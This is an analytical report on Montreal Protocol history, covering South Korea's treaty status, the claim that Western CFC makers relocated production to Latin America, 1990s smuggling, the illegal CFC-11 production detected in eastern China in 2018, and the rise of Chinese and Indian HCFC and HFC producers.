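|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 9,746 | 10,039 | – | – |
| 1998 | 5,726 | 5,299 | 8,733 | – |
| 1999 | 7,238 | 7,403 | 8,000 | 9,154 from July |
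| 2001 | 7,527 | 6,802 | 6,712 | 9,154 |
| 2002 | – | 6,647 | 6,148 | 9,154 |
| 2004 | – | 5,012 | 5,158 | 9,154 |
| 2005 | – | – | 4,577 | 4,577 |
| 2007 | – | – | 1,373 | 1,373 |
| 2010 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

From 2000 to 2002, use exceeded the national plan by at most 8 percent but stayed well within the treaty limit. The low figures for 1998 coincide with an economic crisis, and production recovered the next year.

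In July 2007 the World Bank gave a combined figure of 15,000 tons a year for India and South Korea, which looks too high for that year's output. India's ceiling on CFC production in 2007 was 3,389 tonnes, and 15 percent of South Korea's 1995–97 average is about 1,400 tonnes. Halons would not explain the difference, so the Bank was probably citing capacity or earlier production.

### What trade restrictions achieved

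South Korea is better evidence than China for Barrett's argument about the power of trade restrictions, because the Fund offered it no money and soon asked it to contribute. The ministry expected supply to meet barely a sixth of demand by 1995 and still recommended joining.

South Korea had to give up less consumption than the forecasts suggested. In 1995 it used about 19,300 tonnes of CFCs, halons and methyl chloroform, less than a third of the August forecast. That was still 74 percent more than the ministry had thought the treaty would permit, but reclassification made the excess lawful. Officials might have foreseen the reclassification in 1991, since the treaty let a developing country qualify at any time before 1999, but they did not assume it in their forecasts.

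The threat of trade restrictions also put unusual pressure on South Korea because it exported cars and refrigerators and imported most of its carbon tetrachloride. India had fewer such exports at risk and held out for money. Trade restrictions can therefore replace payments for an economy that depends heavily on members' markets, but the Korean case gives little reason to expect the same elsewhere.

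### A fixed threshold in a growing economy

Demand that grows by 20 percent a year doubles in less than four years, so a country at half the 0.3 kilogram ceiling could cross it while the treaty's members were still discussing its data. South Korea's classification depended heavily on when it joined and how much it used that year.

A country above the ceiling had to cut its CFC use to zero by 1996, but once its use fell below 0.3 kilograms per person, it could claim the longer delay. UNEP's secretariat noticed this problem in 1993 and asked the treaty's expert panels what would happen to the ozone layer if countries cut to just below the ceiling and then used the extra time. South Korea made about 45,700 tonnes of CFCs from 1996 to 2001, almost as much as China was making in a year in the mid-1990s. The original deadline would have prohibited nearly all of South Korea's production in that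 period.

There was a case for the delay because South Korea had joined late, had less than four years to meet the 1996 deadline, and was paying for its own conversion. But the test measured only a country's use of the chemicals that the treaty was phasing out everywhere, not its income or industrial capacity.

As a result, South Korea kept its developing-country terms under the ozone treaty long after it had become rich. In 2019, it gave up developing-country treatment in future World Trade Organization talks. At the time, it met all four criteria that the United States had proposed for ending that treatment, including high income and OECD membership (The Korea Times, 2019). Two years later, the UN's trade and development agency moved it to the developed group (The Korea Times, *UN agency upgrades Korea to developed economy*, 2021). Yet according to Solutions for Our Climate, a Korean environmental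 group, South Korea has until 2045 to cut HFCs by 80 percent under the Protocol's later amendment. Most developing countries have the same deadline.

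## Western firms' subsidiaries and the claim that production was relocated

The CFC makers that expanded in China, India and South Korea were mainly local companies. In Latin America, Western multinationals owned several plants wholly or partly, so they could in principle have moved production there instead of giving it up. A subsidiary in Mexico or Brazil could lawfully make CFCs until 2010, fourteen years after its parent had to stop at home.

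If relocation explains much of the shift in production, multinationals should have built or expanded plants in developing countries after 1987. Their subsidiaries' output should have risen as the parents closed plants at home. If the parents also wanted to keep their old customers, the subsidiaries should have exported some of that output to industrialized countries.

### The Latin American plants

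Four Latin American countries made CFCs. The 1999 figures for Brazil, Argentina and Venezuela below are calculated from UNEP's totals.

| Country | Producers with foreign owners or partners | Earliest evidence | CFC output in 1999, tonnes | End of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | DuPont; Quimobásicos | DuPont on UNEP's 1982 industry list; Quimobásicos producing by 1990 | 5,530, all from Quimobásicos | DuPont 1995; Quimobásicos August 2005 |
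| Brazil | DuPont; Hoechst | both on the 1982 list | about 11,300 | probably by 2005 |
| Argentina | DuPont | on the 1982 list | about 5,900 together with Venezuela | agreed date 2008 |
| Venezuela | Ugine Kuhlmann | on the 1982 list | included with Argentina | agreed date 2007 |

Quimobásicos belonged to Cydsa, a Mexican industrial group that ENN's *Mexico Beats Deadline for Eliminating Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* calls the largest CFC producer in Latin America. Cydsa's minority partner in Quimobásicos was Allied-Signal, the second-largest American CFC maker, later renamed Honeywell. Argentina was a much smaller producer. UNEP's *Decision XIII/21* gives the country's baseline, its 1995–97 average, as 2,745 ODP tonnes.

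The 1982 list is strong evidence against the idea that multinationals entered these countries because of the treaty, since DuPont, Hoechst and Ugine Kuhlmann all had affiliates there at least five years before the Protocol. The evidence for Quimobásicos is weaker, but the company made 6,471 tonnes in 1990, and a plant planned in response to the treaty would have had to reach that scale in little more than two years.

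Plant opening dates alone cannot show whether production was relocated, because a company can also move production by increasing output at an existing plant. Quimobásicos had ample spare capacity to do this. UNIDO's *Project ODS* (2003), a market study of Mexico, gives each of the company's two plants a capacity of 13,120 tonnes a year. Even in the year of its highest output, the company used less than half of the total.

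### What happened in Mexico

Mexico offers the best test of the claim that production was relocated, because UNIDO reports DuPont's output separately from Quimobásicos's. The production figures, in tonnes, cover CFC-11 and CFC-12. The export figures, also in tonnes, include small amounts of other CFCs.

| Year | DuPont | Quimobásicos | Mexican exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4,195 | 6,471 | 2,250 |
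| 1991 | 2,842 | 6,942 | 2,716 |
| 1992 | 3,610 | 6,354 | 3,707 |
| 1993 | 4,462 | 8,063 | 4,656 |
| 1994 | 6,010 | 9,407 | 6,971 |
| 1995 | 2,795 | 11,884 | 10,985 |
| 1996 | 0 | 10,207 | 4,360 |
| 1998 | 0 | 5,678 | 3,909 |
| 2002 | 0 | 5,652 | 4,816 |

The production figures for 1991 to 1994 appear to show relocation. DuPont's Mexican output more than doubled and that of Quimobásicos grew by about a third, while industrialized countries were cutting their production. Exports accounted for three-quarters of the combined increase.

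The amounts were tiny, however, compared with what DuPont was giving up. Its American allowance was about 165,000 tonnes a year, so the 3,200 tonnes it added in Mexico replaced at most 2 percent of that. At the 1980s price of $1.50 per kilogram, its entire Mexican output in 1994 was worth about $9 million, while the company's CFC sales had once been around $600 million a year.

DuPont ended CFC production in Mexico by the end of 1995, although the treaty would have let it continue until 2010. A company using Mexico to escape the 1996 deadline would have kept the plant open and probably expanded it.

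Quimobásicos kept producing CFCs but did not take over the lost American output. By 1998 it was making less than in 1990. *Producción de sustancias agotadoras del ozono estratosférico*, a data series from Mexico's environment ministry (SEMARNAT), shows a brief recovery to 8,694 tonnes in 2003, after the company had agreed to close. It may have been selling what it could before the deadline.

SEMARNAT's and UNIDO's totals show the same rise and fall but differ by up to 12 percent between 1995 and 1998. SEMARNAT puts the 1995 peak at 15,737 tonnes, compared with UNIDO's 14,679, and shows a sharper fall the next year, to 8,959. SEMARNAT's series fits Mexico's reported consumption much better. Adding imports to its production figures, subtracting exports and weighting each CFC by its ODP gives 4,859 tonnes for both 1995 and 1996, exactly the consumption UNIDO lists for each year. But identical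 consumption in two successive years is suspicious, and somebody may have adjusted the production figures to fit.

### Did the CFCs go back to industrialized countries?

Before 1996, Mexican producers could lawfully sell CFCs to the United States or Europe as long as the buyer's country stayed within its consumption limit. From 1996, the treaty prohibited almost all such sales. Mexican exports reached 10,985 tonnes in 1995 and fell by 60 percent in 1996. Some American or European buyers may therefore have stocked up on Mexican CFCs before the deadline.

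National export totals cannot confirm this because they do not separate sales by destination. DuPont's closure also removed one of the two exporters. According to UNIDO, Mexico's exports went mainly to Central and South America by 2000. *Mexico*, a news item from the International Institute of Refrigeration (IIR), names Asia as another market for Quimobásicos.

Mexico's rising exports do not necessarily mean that companies had moved production there to serve foreign customers. Mexico was phasing out CFCs faster than the Montreal Protocol required, and its domestic use fell from about 10,300 tonnes in 1989 to about 4,900 in 1995. Producers that lost customers at home had reason to look for others abroad. The fall in domestic use added almost as much to the supply available for export as the growth in output did.

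### Closures in the other three countries

Together the four Latin American countries made about a fifth less CFC in 1999 than in 1986. Production rose temporarily in Mexico between those years, and perhaps elsewhere, but any extra production had ended by 1999.

Brazil is the most plausible remaining case of relocation, because both foreign producers on the 1982 list were large multinationals and the country was still making about 11,300 tonnes in 1999. Brazil had probably stopped production by 2005. IIR reports that closing Quimobásicos would cut Latin American output by 60 percent. Mexico had made 8,044 tonnes the year before, which implies that the rest of the region made roughly 5,400. Argentina and Venezuela had made about 5,900 in 1999, so Brazil was probably making little or nothing.

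TEAP lists production closures that the Multilateral Fund financed in Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela, but none in Brazil. If multinationals owned all the Brazilian capacity, the Fund's rules on foreign ownership could explain this.

### Growth in locally owned companies

Growth in China, India and South Korea more than accounts for the rise in Article 5 production between 1986 and 1999. The countries where Western subsidiaries were most important contributed nothing to the net growth.

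The producers in the three countries were mainly local: four Indian companies, Ulsan Chemical in South Korea, and state enterprises and many smaller firms in China. The Fund's attention to foreign ownership in China suggests that some plants there might have had Western shareholders. But a large transfer of production is hard to reconcile with China's heavy imports in 1991, or with Zhao and Ortolano's account that domestic output then rose to meet local demand.

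Locally owned companies thus explain the growth much better than relocated multinationals do. A weaker version of the relocation claim still holds for Mexico in the early 1990s, when a DuPont subsidiary and a company partly owned by Allied-Signal both raised output while their American owners were cutting back.

### When the users moved

The evidence of relocation is clearer for companies that used CFCs than for companies that made them. Some of the small foam manufacturers in Guangzhou had moved there from Hong Kong in the early 1990s. Hong Kong was then a British territory and followed the industrialized countries' phase-out timetable, so a foam maker that moved the short distance to Guangzhou could use CFCs for more than a decade longer. But many may have moved mainly for cheaper land and labour, as other Hong Kong manufacturers did at the time.

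Suppose a foam maker in Hong Kong uses 10 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, all imported from Europe. If it moves to Guangzhou and buys from a Chinese plant, 10 tonnes of consumption shift from Hong Kong to China, and 10 tonnes of production shift from Europe to China, although no CFC maker has moved. National production figures would look the same if the European company had built a plant in China.

The Montreal Protocol did little to prevent this kind of relocation. Its rules on products containing CFCs restricted trade with non-members, but China joined in 1991. Members could still sell foam containing CFCs to each other unless the importing country's laws banned it.

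### Why relocation offered so little

The largest obstacle to relocating production was the Montreal Protocol's limit on consumption, which counted imports. An American company could not close a plant at home, make the same amount in Brazil and ship it back. From 1996 a relocated plant could sell only to developing countries, apart from small exemptions.

Multinationals could already supply customers in developing countries from their plants at home, so they had no need to build new ones abroad. TEAP reports that industrialized countries' production in 1996 was limited to 34,000 tonnes for essential uses and developing countries' basic needs. Most European plants had stopped by 2000, but one ran until 2009 to make the amounts the treaty's members still allowed.

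Under the Fund's rules, foreign ownership also reduced the payment for closing a plant. According to Seidel and colleagues, the Fund took exports to industrialized countries into account as well. If both deductions were fully proportional, a plant that would otherwise receive $10 million for closing would receive $5.1 million if it were 49 percent foreign-owned. If it also sent a fifth of its output to industrialized countries, the payment would fall to about $4.1 million. A wholly foreign-owned plant would receive nothing.

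Quimobásicos received about $30 million to close, according to IPS's *Mexico Speeds Up CFC Elimination* (2005). That is roughly $2.70 per kilogram of Mexico's average output in 1995–97, compared with $3.19 in China and $3.62 in India. Honeywell's stake in Quimobásicos may explain the lower rate, but bargaining affected all three settlements.

These deductions reduced the payment for closing a relocated plant, but they did not stop companies from opening one and keeping all the profits until 2010. The rules would have discouraged a company from building a plant mainly to be paid for closing it, and the Fund separately restricted payments for facilities built after 1995.

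### Did the companies keep their promises?

In March 1988 DuPont set itself the goal of phasing out CFCs completely. It ended production in Mexico seven years later, in line with the deadline for its American plants, but it stayed in the CFC business there. In 2003 UNIDO named DuPont and Quimobásicos as the only two companies allowed to import CFCs or the carbon tetrachloride needed to make them. Mexican imports of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had risen from 36 tonnes in 1997 to 2,095 tonnes in 1998, so a company that no longer made CFCs could still sell them. The evidence from Brazil is less certain. Production there seems to have continued for at least four years after DuPont stopped production in Mexico.

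Quimobásicos planned to stop producing CFCs at the end of 2004 or in 2005, and did so on 25 August 2005. This was before the 2006 date in Mexico's agreement with the Multilateral Fund and more than four years before the Montreal Protocol's deadline. IPS put the company's CFC output at over 9,000 tons a year, somewhat above the official figures.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

During the 1990s smugglers also brought CFCs into the United States and Europe, where people still owned millions of cars, refrigerators and air conditioners designed for CFC-12. The treaty had restricted new supplies but did not require owners to replace working equipment. UNEP calls this illegal trade a side effect of the phase-out.

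American tax law made smuggling especially profitable. In 1995 the federal tax on CFC-12 was $5.35 a pound, or about $11.80 per kilogram, nearly eight times what the chemical had cost in the 1980s. A smuggler who avoided the tax saved about $160 on a standard 30-pound cylinder and about $160,000 on a container of 1,000 cylinders, not counting any premium buyers paid because of scarcity.

One way to import CFCs illegally was to label new CFCs as recycled, because the treaty did not count recycled material as production and the two are chemically the same. Another was to declare that a shipment was only passing through on its way to a developing country, then sell it locally. Customs officers could not tell from a cylinder's contents alone whether the import was legal, so they had to check its origin or final destination.

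Smuggling did not depend on foreign ownership. A trader could buy from any producer still operating, including the Russian plants that exceeded their limits in 1999, and the producer did not have to know where the cylinders went. Smuggling may account for part of the gap between reported CFC exports and imports that year.

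## The illegal CFC-11 production found in 2018

In the 1990s, smugglers could buy CFCs from plants that were still allowed to operate, but after 2010 almost no CFC production was legal anywhere. Countries had reported making hardly any CFC-11 since 2006, yet factories in eastern China were probably making it again from about 2013. Scientists discovered this because the atmosphere contained more CFC-11 than could be explained by the production that governments had reported.

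### A decline that slowed

NOAA and AGAGE, an international research programme, each track CFC-11 at a network of remote sites around the world. The concentration peaked at about 265 parts per trillion (ppt) in 1994 and fell by a steady 2.1 ppt a year from 2002 to 2012.

In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half. Earlier projections showed the decline speeding up, because the old foam and equipment that still held CFC-11 (the "bank") should have leaked less each year.

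CFC-11 emissions averaged an estimated 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in 2014–16. That was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 ± 13 percent, above the average for 2002–12.

### Working out emissions from concentrations

Nobody can measure the world's CFC-11 emissions directly. Scientists calculate them from the amount in the atmosphere and the rate at which sunlight destroys it. If B is the amount in the atmosphere, τ is the average lifetime of a molecule and E is yearly emissions, then:

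yearly change in B = E − B/τ

E = B/τ + yearly change in B

In 2015, for example, the air contained about 231 ppt of CFC-11, and 1 ppt across the whole atmosphere is roughly 23,000 tonnes, so B was about 5.3 million tonnes. With a lifetime of 57.5 years, the atmosphere destroyed about 92,000 tonnes a year. But the concentration was falling by only about 1.1 ppt a year, or 25,000 tonnes. New emissions must have replaced the other 67,000 tonnes.

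The usual best estimate of CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime is 52 years, with a range of 43 to 67. Using 52 years, the same calculation gives emissions of 77,000 tonnes. A shorter lifetime also raises the estimates for earlier years, so it has little effect on the increase. Montzka and colleagues found that the whole range of lifetimes added only about 1,500 tonnes to the uncertainty in the increase.

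The lifetime matters more when comparing total emissions with the amount old products should release. In *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*, Lickley, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) concluded that CFC lifetimes are probably shorter than the recommended values. They estimated unexpected CFC-11 emissions of about 23,000 tonnes a year in 2014–16.

### Could anything else explain it?

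Changes in the weather can make emissions appear to rise. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 mainly in the stratosphere, so when less air moves between the stratosphere and the lower atmosphere, more CFC-11 stays near the ground. The 2018 study ran simulations with recorded weather and found that this effect might account for up to half of the apparent increase.

Weather could not account for all of the slowdown in CFC-11's decline. The concentration in the northern hemisphere exceeded that in the southern by 1.8 ppt in 2012 and by 2.9 ppt in 2014–17, and simulations with constant emissions did not reproduce that growth. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so a widening gap suggests a new source in the north. The later paper *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) corrected the estimates for weather and still found that annual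 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, though its margin of error, 7,000 tonnes, was wider than before.

Old foam that still held CFC-11 was another possible source. For this bank to explain the emissions, the share escaping each year would have had to double within about 15 years. Demolition of old buildings might increase leakage, but the increase should have appeared first in the rich countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* also found that leakage from the bank did not fit the increase in emissions after 2012.

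HCFC-22 plants can make some CFC-11 by accident, but the amounts should be small and operators would normally capture them. Volcanoes and other natural sources are not a plausible cause. Chipperfield and colleagues note that air trapped in polar snow from before the CFC industry began contains no detectable CFC-11. Unreported production was therefore the most likely explanation.

### Tracing the source to eastern China

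The first clue to the location came from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, which receives some air from East Asia in autumn. After 2012, samples with high CFC-11 also tended to have high levels of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial chemicals that East Asia emits in large amounts. But Hawaii is too far from East Asia for its measurements to identify a country or province.

Two stations were much closer, one at Gosan on Jeju Island in South Korea and the other on the small Japanese island of Hateruma. Gosan is about 500 kilometres north-east of Shanghai, and the prevailing wind there blows from the north-west, according to *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia*. Both stations recorded brief spikes in CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the spikes had grown since 2013. Most stations in Europe and North America showed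 no such change.

Researchers then used weather records to simulate where each plume had come from. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every 1,000 tonnes a year emitted in a province would add 2 ppt to a particular plume at Gosan. If the station measures 12 ppt above background and no other region lies upwind, the province emits about 6,000 tonnes a year. In practice several regions contributed to each plume, so the researchers looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched thousands of measurements.

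In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, scientists from the project placed the increase mainly in Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, which more than doubled its total. The scientists attributed at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise to the region.

Chipperfield and colleagues later put the uncertainty in the regional increase at plus or minus 4,000 tonnes. They estimated that eastern China caused 60 percent of the global rise, plus or minus 40 percentage points, so its share could be anywhere from a fifth to all of it. Any remainder could have come from elsewhere in China or from another country, or it could reflect errors in the regional or global estimate.

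### Why foam makers chose CFC-11

The atmospheric data could identify a region but not individual factories. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, looked for the factories on the ground. For *Blowing it* (2018), EIA researchers posed as buyers and spoke to producers and traders. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, in the form of moulded panels and spray foam, which the construction industry was buying in large amounts.

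The companies said they preferred CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. China first restricted HCFCs, the substitutes that many foam makers had adopted, in 2013, and some companies may have responded by returning to CFC-11 instead of switching to newer chemicals. Emissions started to rise that year, but the timing alone does not prove that the restriction caused the increase.

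Executives told EIA that most of the industry used CFC-11. This claim is uncertain because sellers have good reason to tell a prospective buyer that everyone does the same, and because eighteen companies are a small sample of an industry that had more than 1,000 small firms in the 1990s. The executives' admissions that their own companies used CFC-11 are more reliable, since independent laboratory tests for EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* found the chemical in foam samples from companies it had investigated.

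### How much the factories made

The factories must have made much more CFC-11 than reached the air, because foam traps much of it. Industry estimates suggest that 4 to 10 percent escapes during production and another 17 to 50 percent while the foam is being blown, for a total early loss of about 20 to 55 percent. An extra 20,000 tonnes of emissions a year could therefore mean production of about 36,000 to 99,000 tonnes, ignoring later leaks from the new foam.

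In their 2021 study, Montzka and colleagues estimated unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. They calculated that it could have been as high as 160,000 tonnes a year, but thought such amounts less likely because reported CFC-11 production in all developing countries had peaked below 50,000 tonnes in the late 1990s. At the 1980s price of $1.50 per kilogram, production of 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes would have been worth $38 million to $150 million a year.

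These volumes could have come from many small plants or a few large ones. If each plant made about 1,200 tonnes a year, the average for China's CFC plants in 1999, there would have been between 21 and 83 of them. TEAP's estimates imply that one large HCFC-22 plant, converted to CFC-11, could have made 50,000 tonnes. Small plants would have been easier to hide and replace, and they fit the accounts of traders supplying many foam makers. CHEManager, a trade publication, reports that EIA and the New York Times traced some emissions to a refrigerants plant in Shandong. The evidence does not establish how much of the illegal output came from small plants.

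The illegal producers all needed carbon tetrachloride. At perfect yield, making 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 takes 28,000 to 112,000 tonnes of it. The producers could have bought it from plants that lawfully made it as feedstock, and some of it probably leaked on the way. Carbon tetrachloride emissions from eastern China rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–12 to 10,000 in 2014–17, then fell back to roughly their earlier level by 2019.

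### What Chinese inspectors found

China began a nationwide inspection campaign in 2018. By November it had closed at least one illegal CFC-11 factory, according to EIA's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2018). The country's plastics processing association also urged its members to boycott illegal foaming agents. At the treaty meetings of 2018 and 2019, Chinese officials confirmed that inspectors had found banned substances. According to idw, a German science news service, they reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production equipment.

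The quantities inspectors found were very small compared with the atmospheric estimates. China also denied being the main source of the rise and argued that the emissions were too large to come from one source. The second point is reasonable, because the measurements left part of the global increase unexplained, but it does not account for the extra 7,000 tonnes a year from eastern China. Even at the highest loss rates, foam makers would have had to use at least 12,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year to release that much.

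Inspectors might have found so little because the 2018 study gave producers warning, and a small plant can dismantle its equipment or empty its tanks before anyone arrives. Officials might also have understated what they found, since a large illegal industry would have embarrassed them. Atmospheric measurements cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they show how much CFC-11 escaped but not who made it.

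### Emissions fall again

Global CFC-11 emissions fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to their level before the rise. By early 2020 the atmospheric concentration was falling by 1 percent a year, faster than either network had recorded before. Samples at Mauna Loa no longer showed high CFC-11 together with other East Asian pollution, although as much air was arriving from the region as before. The table gives the changes in thousands of tonnes a year.

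| | World | Eastern China | Eastern China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise from 2008–12 to 2014–17 | 13 ± 7 (to 2014–18) | 7 ± 4 | 60% ± 40 |
| Fall from 2014–17 to 2019 | 18 ± 6 | 10 ± 3 | 60% ± 30 |

The fall was complete before the end of 2019, so the pandemic did not cause it. Chemycal, a chemicals news service, carried an EIA account that the decline continued through 2020 and into early 2021.

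Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits the scientific studies and factory investigations with prompting the Chinese crackdown. The timing broadly supports this, but some production may have stopped earlier. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which CFC-11 plants usually also make, dropped suddenly in about 2016, and its carbon tetrachloride emissions followed in about 2017. Foam makers could have kept using stockpiled CFC-11 for a year or two after producers cut back. The Conversation (2019) also reported that Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants over the previous several years.

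Global CFC-11 emissions were still high in 2018 and fell by a quarter the next year. Publicity and enforcement therefore probably ended the illegal production sooner, even if they were not the only reason it stopped.

Using about 12,000 air samples from two sites, *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated that the region emitted 7,600 tonnes a year, plus or minus 1,700, of carbon tetrachloride, the main ingredient of CFC-11. The study named machinery and chemical manufacturing as possible sources. The emissions show that China had not brought losses of carbon tetrachloride under control. They do not show that anyone had resumed making CFC-11, since the chemical also leaks from legal uses.

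### The damage to the ozone layer

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that unexpected emissions from 2012 to 2019 totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. They expect these emissions to delay the ozone layer's recovery by about 0.4 to 1.3 years globally, and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. If emissions had stayed at their 2002–16 average, the delay would have been about seven years at middle latitudes and twenty near the poles.

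The illegal CFC-11 inside foam will leak out over decades and cause further damage, even though the factories have closed. By 2020, it may have added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's bank of stored CFC-11.

### How much depended on luck

Illegal producers in China evaded the worldwide ban for at least five years, even though the country had received large sums to close its CFC industry and had certified the dismantling of its old equipment. Measurements of the gas at a few stations revealed the breach without access to any factory or company records. Because much of the gas came from an area under one government's authority, that government could act without waiting for a new treaty or for other producing countries to agree.

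The factories' location made detection much easier. Gosan happened to be downwind and had taken frequent measurements since 2008, so scientists could compare the air before and after 2013. The scientists who traced the emissions say they could not have located the source if it had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China. Nor could they have located one in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa, where monitoring was too sparse.

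China had its own instruments nearer the source. Chipperfield and colleagues list a continuous monitoring station at Shangdianzi, north-east of Beijing, and seven sites where researchers took weekly samples. But the Shangdianzi data were not in the public databases, so outside scientists could not download them to check emissions from the neighbouring provinces.

The scale of production also affected whether it could be detected. Measurement error alone makes the yearly estimate of global emissions uncertain by 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes, and unusual weather can distort it for three to five years. A plant supplying foam makers with 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year would cause early emissions of roughly 1,000 to 2,750 tonnes. The global networks would probably miss such a plant, and only a station downwind could reveal it.

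## From CFCs to HCFCs and HFCs: how Chinese and Indian firms became leading producers

While illegal factories in eastern China were making CFC-11, a much larger legal industry was making the chemicals that had replaced CFCs. By 2018 China supplied about 90 percent of the world's HCFCs, according to the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018). CHEAA, the association of Chinese appliance makers, reports that government quotas for 2026 let companies make 151,411 tonnes of HCFCs and 797,845 tonnes of HFCs. The two quotas together almost equal the world's CFC output in 1985.

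HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the Montreal Protocol's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs too.

### From CFC plants to refrigerant companies

A CFC plant could switch to HCFC-22 with much of the same equipment, and Indian producers usually did so. Chaturvedi and colleagues counted five Indian HCFC makers in 2016 and reported that all had once made CFCs. That may be a slight exaggeration, because only four companies were making CFCs when India agreed to stop.

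The table covers three companies in each country. The HCFC-22 quotas are estimates by Guosen Securities, a Chinese broker, reported in Stock News' *Reduction in Second-Generation Refrigerant Quotas, Increased Flexibility in Third-Generation Refrigerant Quotas* (2025). The volumes for Sanmei and Juhua come from two brokers' notes on annual results, Chen and Ma (2026) and *25年业绩高增，看好制冷剂高景气延续* (2026). The Indian entries describe the companies as they were in 2016.

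| Company | Older products | Later products and scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dongyue, China | HCFC-22 | HFC-32 by 2015; HCFC-22 quota of about 43,000 tonnes for 2026 |
| Juhua, China | HCFC-22 | HFC-32 by 2015; 340,000 tonnes of refrigerants sold in 2025; HCFC-22 quota of about 38,100 tonnes for 2026 |
| Sanmei, China | HCFC-22, HCFC-141b | 167,800 tonnes of refrigerants made in 2025, including HFC-134a and HFC-32 |
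| SRF, India | CFCs and HCFCs from 1989 | HFC-134a from 2006, with capacity for 17,500 tonnes a year |
| Gujarat Fluorochemicals, India | CFCs and HCFCs | HCFC-22 as a raw material for PTFE, the plastic in non-stick pans |
| Navin Fluorine, India | CFCs | HCFC-22; an agreement with Honeywell on a newer refrigerant |

Several of these companies make their own raw materials. In its *2026年半年度主要经营数据公告* (2026), a filing on the first half of 2026, Sanmei (三美股份) reported making 72,777 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride (HF) and selling 40,136. It used most of the rest in its own products. At the company's average selling price, the 0.78 tonnes of HF that goes into a tonne of HFC-134a would cost about 8,100 yuan, or a sixth of Sanmei's average refrigerant price per tonne. Juhua (巨化股份, 2026) combines fluorine chemistry with the production of chlorine, the other main ingredient.

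Chinese producers also had a large domestic market. The World Bank estimated that China accounted for 60 percent of the world's HCFC consumption. Almost all air conditioners sold in Chinese homes now contain HFC-32. In 2016, SRF planned to convert 5,000 tonnes of its HFC-134a capacity to HFC-32. About half of China's HFC output is for export, based on figures from SunSirs, a commodity data company, which puts the 2026 quota for domestic sales at 394,100 tonnes.

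### HFC-134a without a foreign licence

Experience with CFCs was not enough to make HFC-134a, which required new plants and a harder process. China used $17 million of its CFC grant to finance a factory in Xi'an that could make 5,000 tonnes a year. Seidel and colleagues report that the company used its own patented process, so it did not need a licence from DuPont or ICI. At the 2015 price of $7 per kilogram, the factory's full output would have been worth $35 million a year.

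Indian companies had good reasons to reject the licence terms that foreign patent holders offered. The high fee would have raised their costs above those of the patent holders, and a minority stake in a joint venture would have meant giving up control. Limits on exports would have hurt an industry that had probably sold most of its CFCs abroad. SRF developed its own process and opened its plant in 2006, sixteen years after the first commercial plants.

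Patents may have caused some of this delay, but demand probably mattered more. DuPont filed its first patent on making HFC-134a in 1980, and under American rules it would have expired by 2000, but production in Article 5 countries grew quickly only from about 2005. Those countries could still use cheap CFC-12 until 2010, which left few local customers for HFC-134a, a much more expensive substitute. Later process patents could also have delayed new producers, and Seidel and colleagues say it is unclear which cause was stronger.

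By about 2015, Article 5 countries made half of the world's HFC-134a, mostly in locally owned plants in China. China's HFC-134a quota for 2026 is 211,500 tonnes, about four times the roughly 50,000 tonnes that the whole world made in the mid-1990s. Sanmei's quota alone was about 52,000 tonnes in 2025. The Chinese industry claims more than 80 percent of the world's HFC production quotas, but its share of output is smaller because India's limits do not begin until 2028.

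The Xi'an factory accounts for little of this growth directly. Its original capacity equals about 2 percent of China's present HFC-134a quota.

### Paying for HCFC plants, and paying twice

HCFCs are only a temporary substitute, and Article 5 countries must end almost all production for controlled uses by 2030. The Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million over 17 years to do so. The agreement covered about 92 percent of the HCFCs that Article 5 countries made for those uses. China's share had hardly changed by 2018, when the World Bank put it at 90 percent of world production.

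The grant can look small or generous depending on whether HCFCs are measured by weight or by ozone depletion potential (ODP). China's baseline output was 434,297 tonnes a year, so the Fund offered about 89 cents per kilogram, compared with the $3.19 it had paid for CFCs. But HCFCs have low ODPs, and the Chinese government's plan for 2025–2030 puts the baseline at 29,100 ODP tonnes. The Fund therefore offered about $13 per ODP kilogram, four times the CFC rate. Donors also gained a climate benefit, since HCFCs are strong greenhouse gases.

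China had used auctions to choose which CFC plants to pay, but for HCFCs it paid a fixed amount per kilogram. By 2018, five of the 28 HCFC producers had closed completely, and the programme had removed almost 110,000 tonnes of annual capacity, some of it already idle. The World Bank warned that production and demand had to fall together, because excess supply would make HCFCs cheap and discourage users from switching, while a shortage would encourage illegal production.

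In 2007 the treaty's members set an earlier deadline for HCFCs, and the dispute over second payments, which India's agreement had ruled out, reopened. The dispute concerned converted plants in Mexico, India, Argentina, North Korea and Venezuela, the countries that made the other 8 percent.

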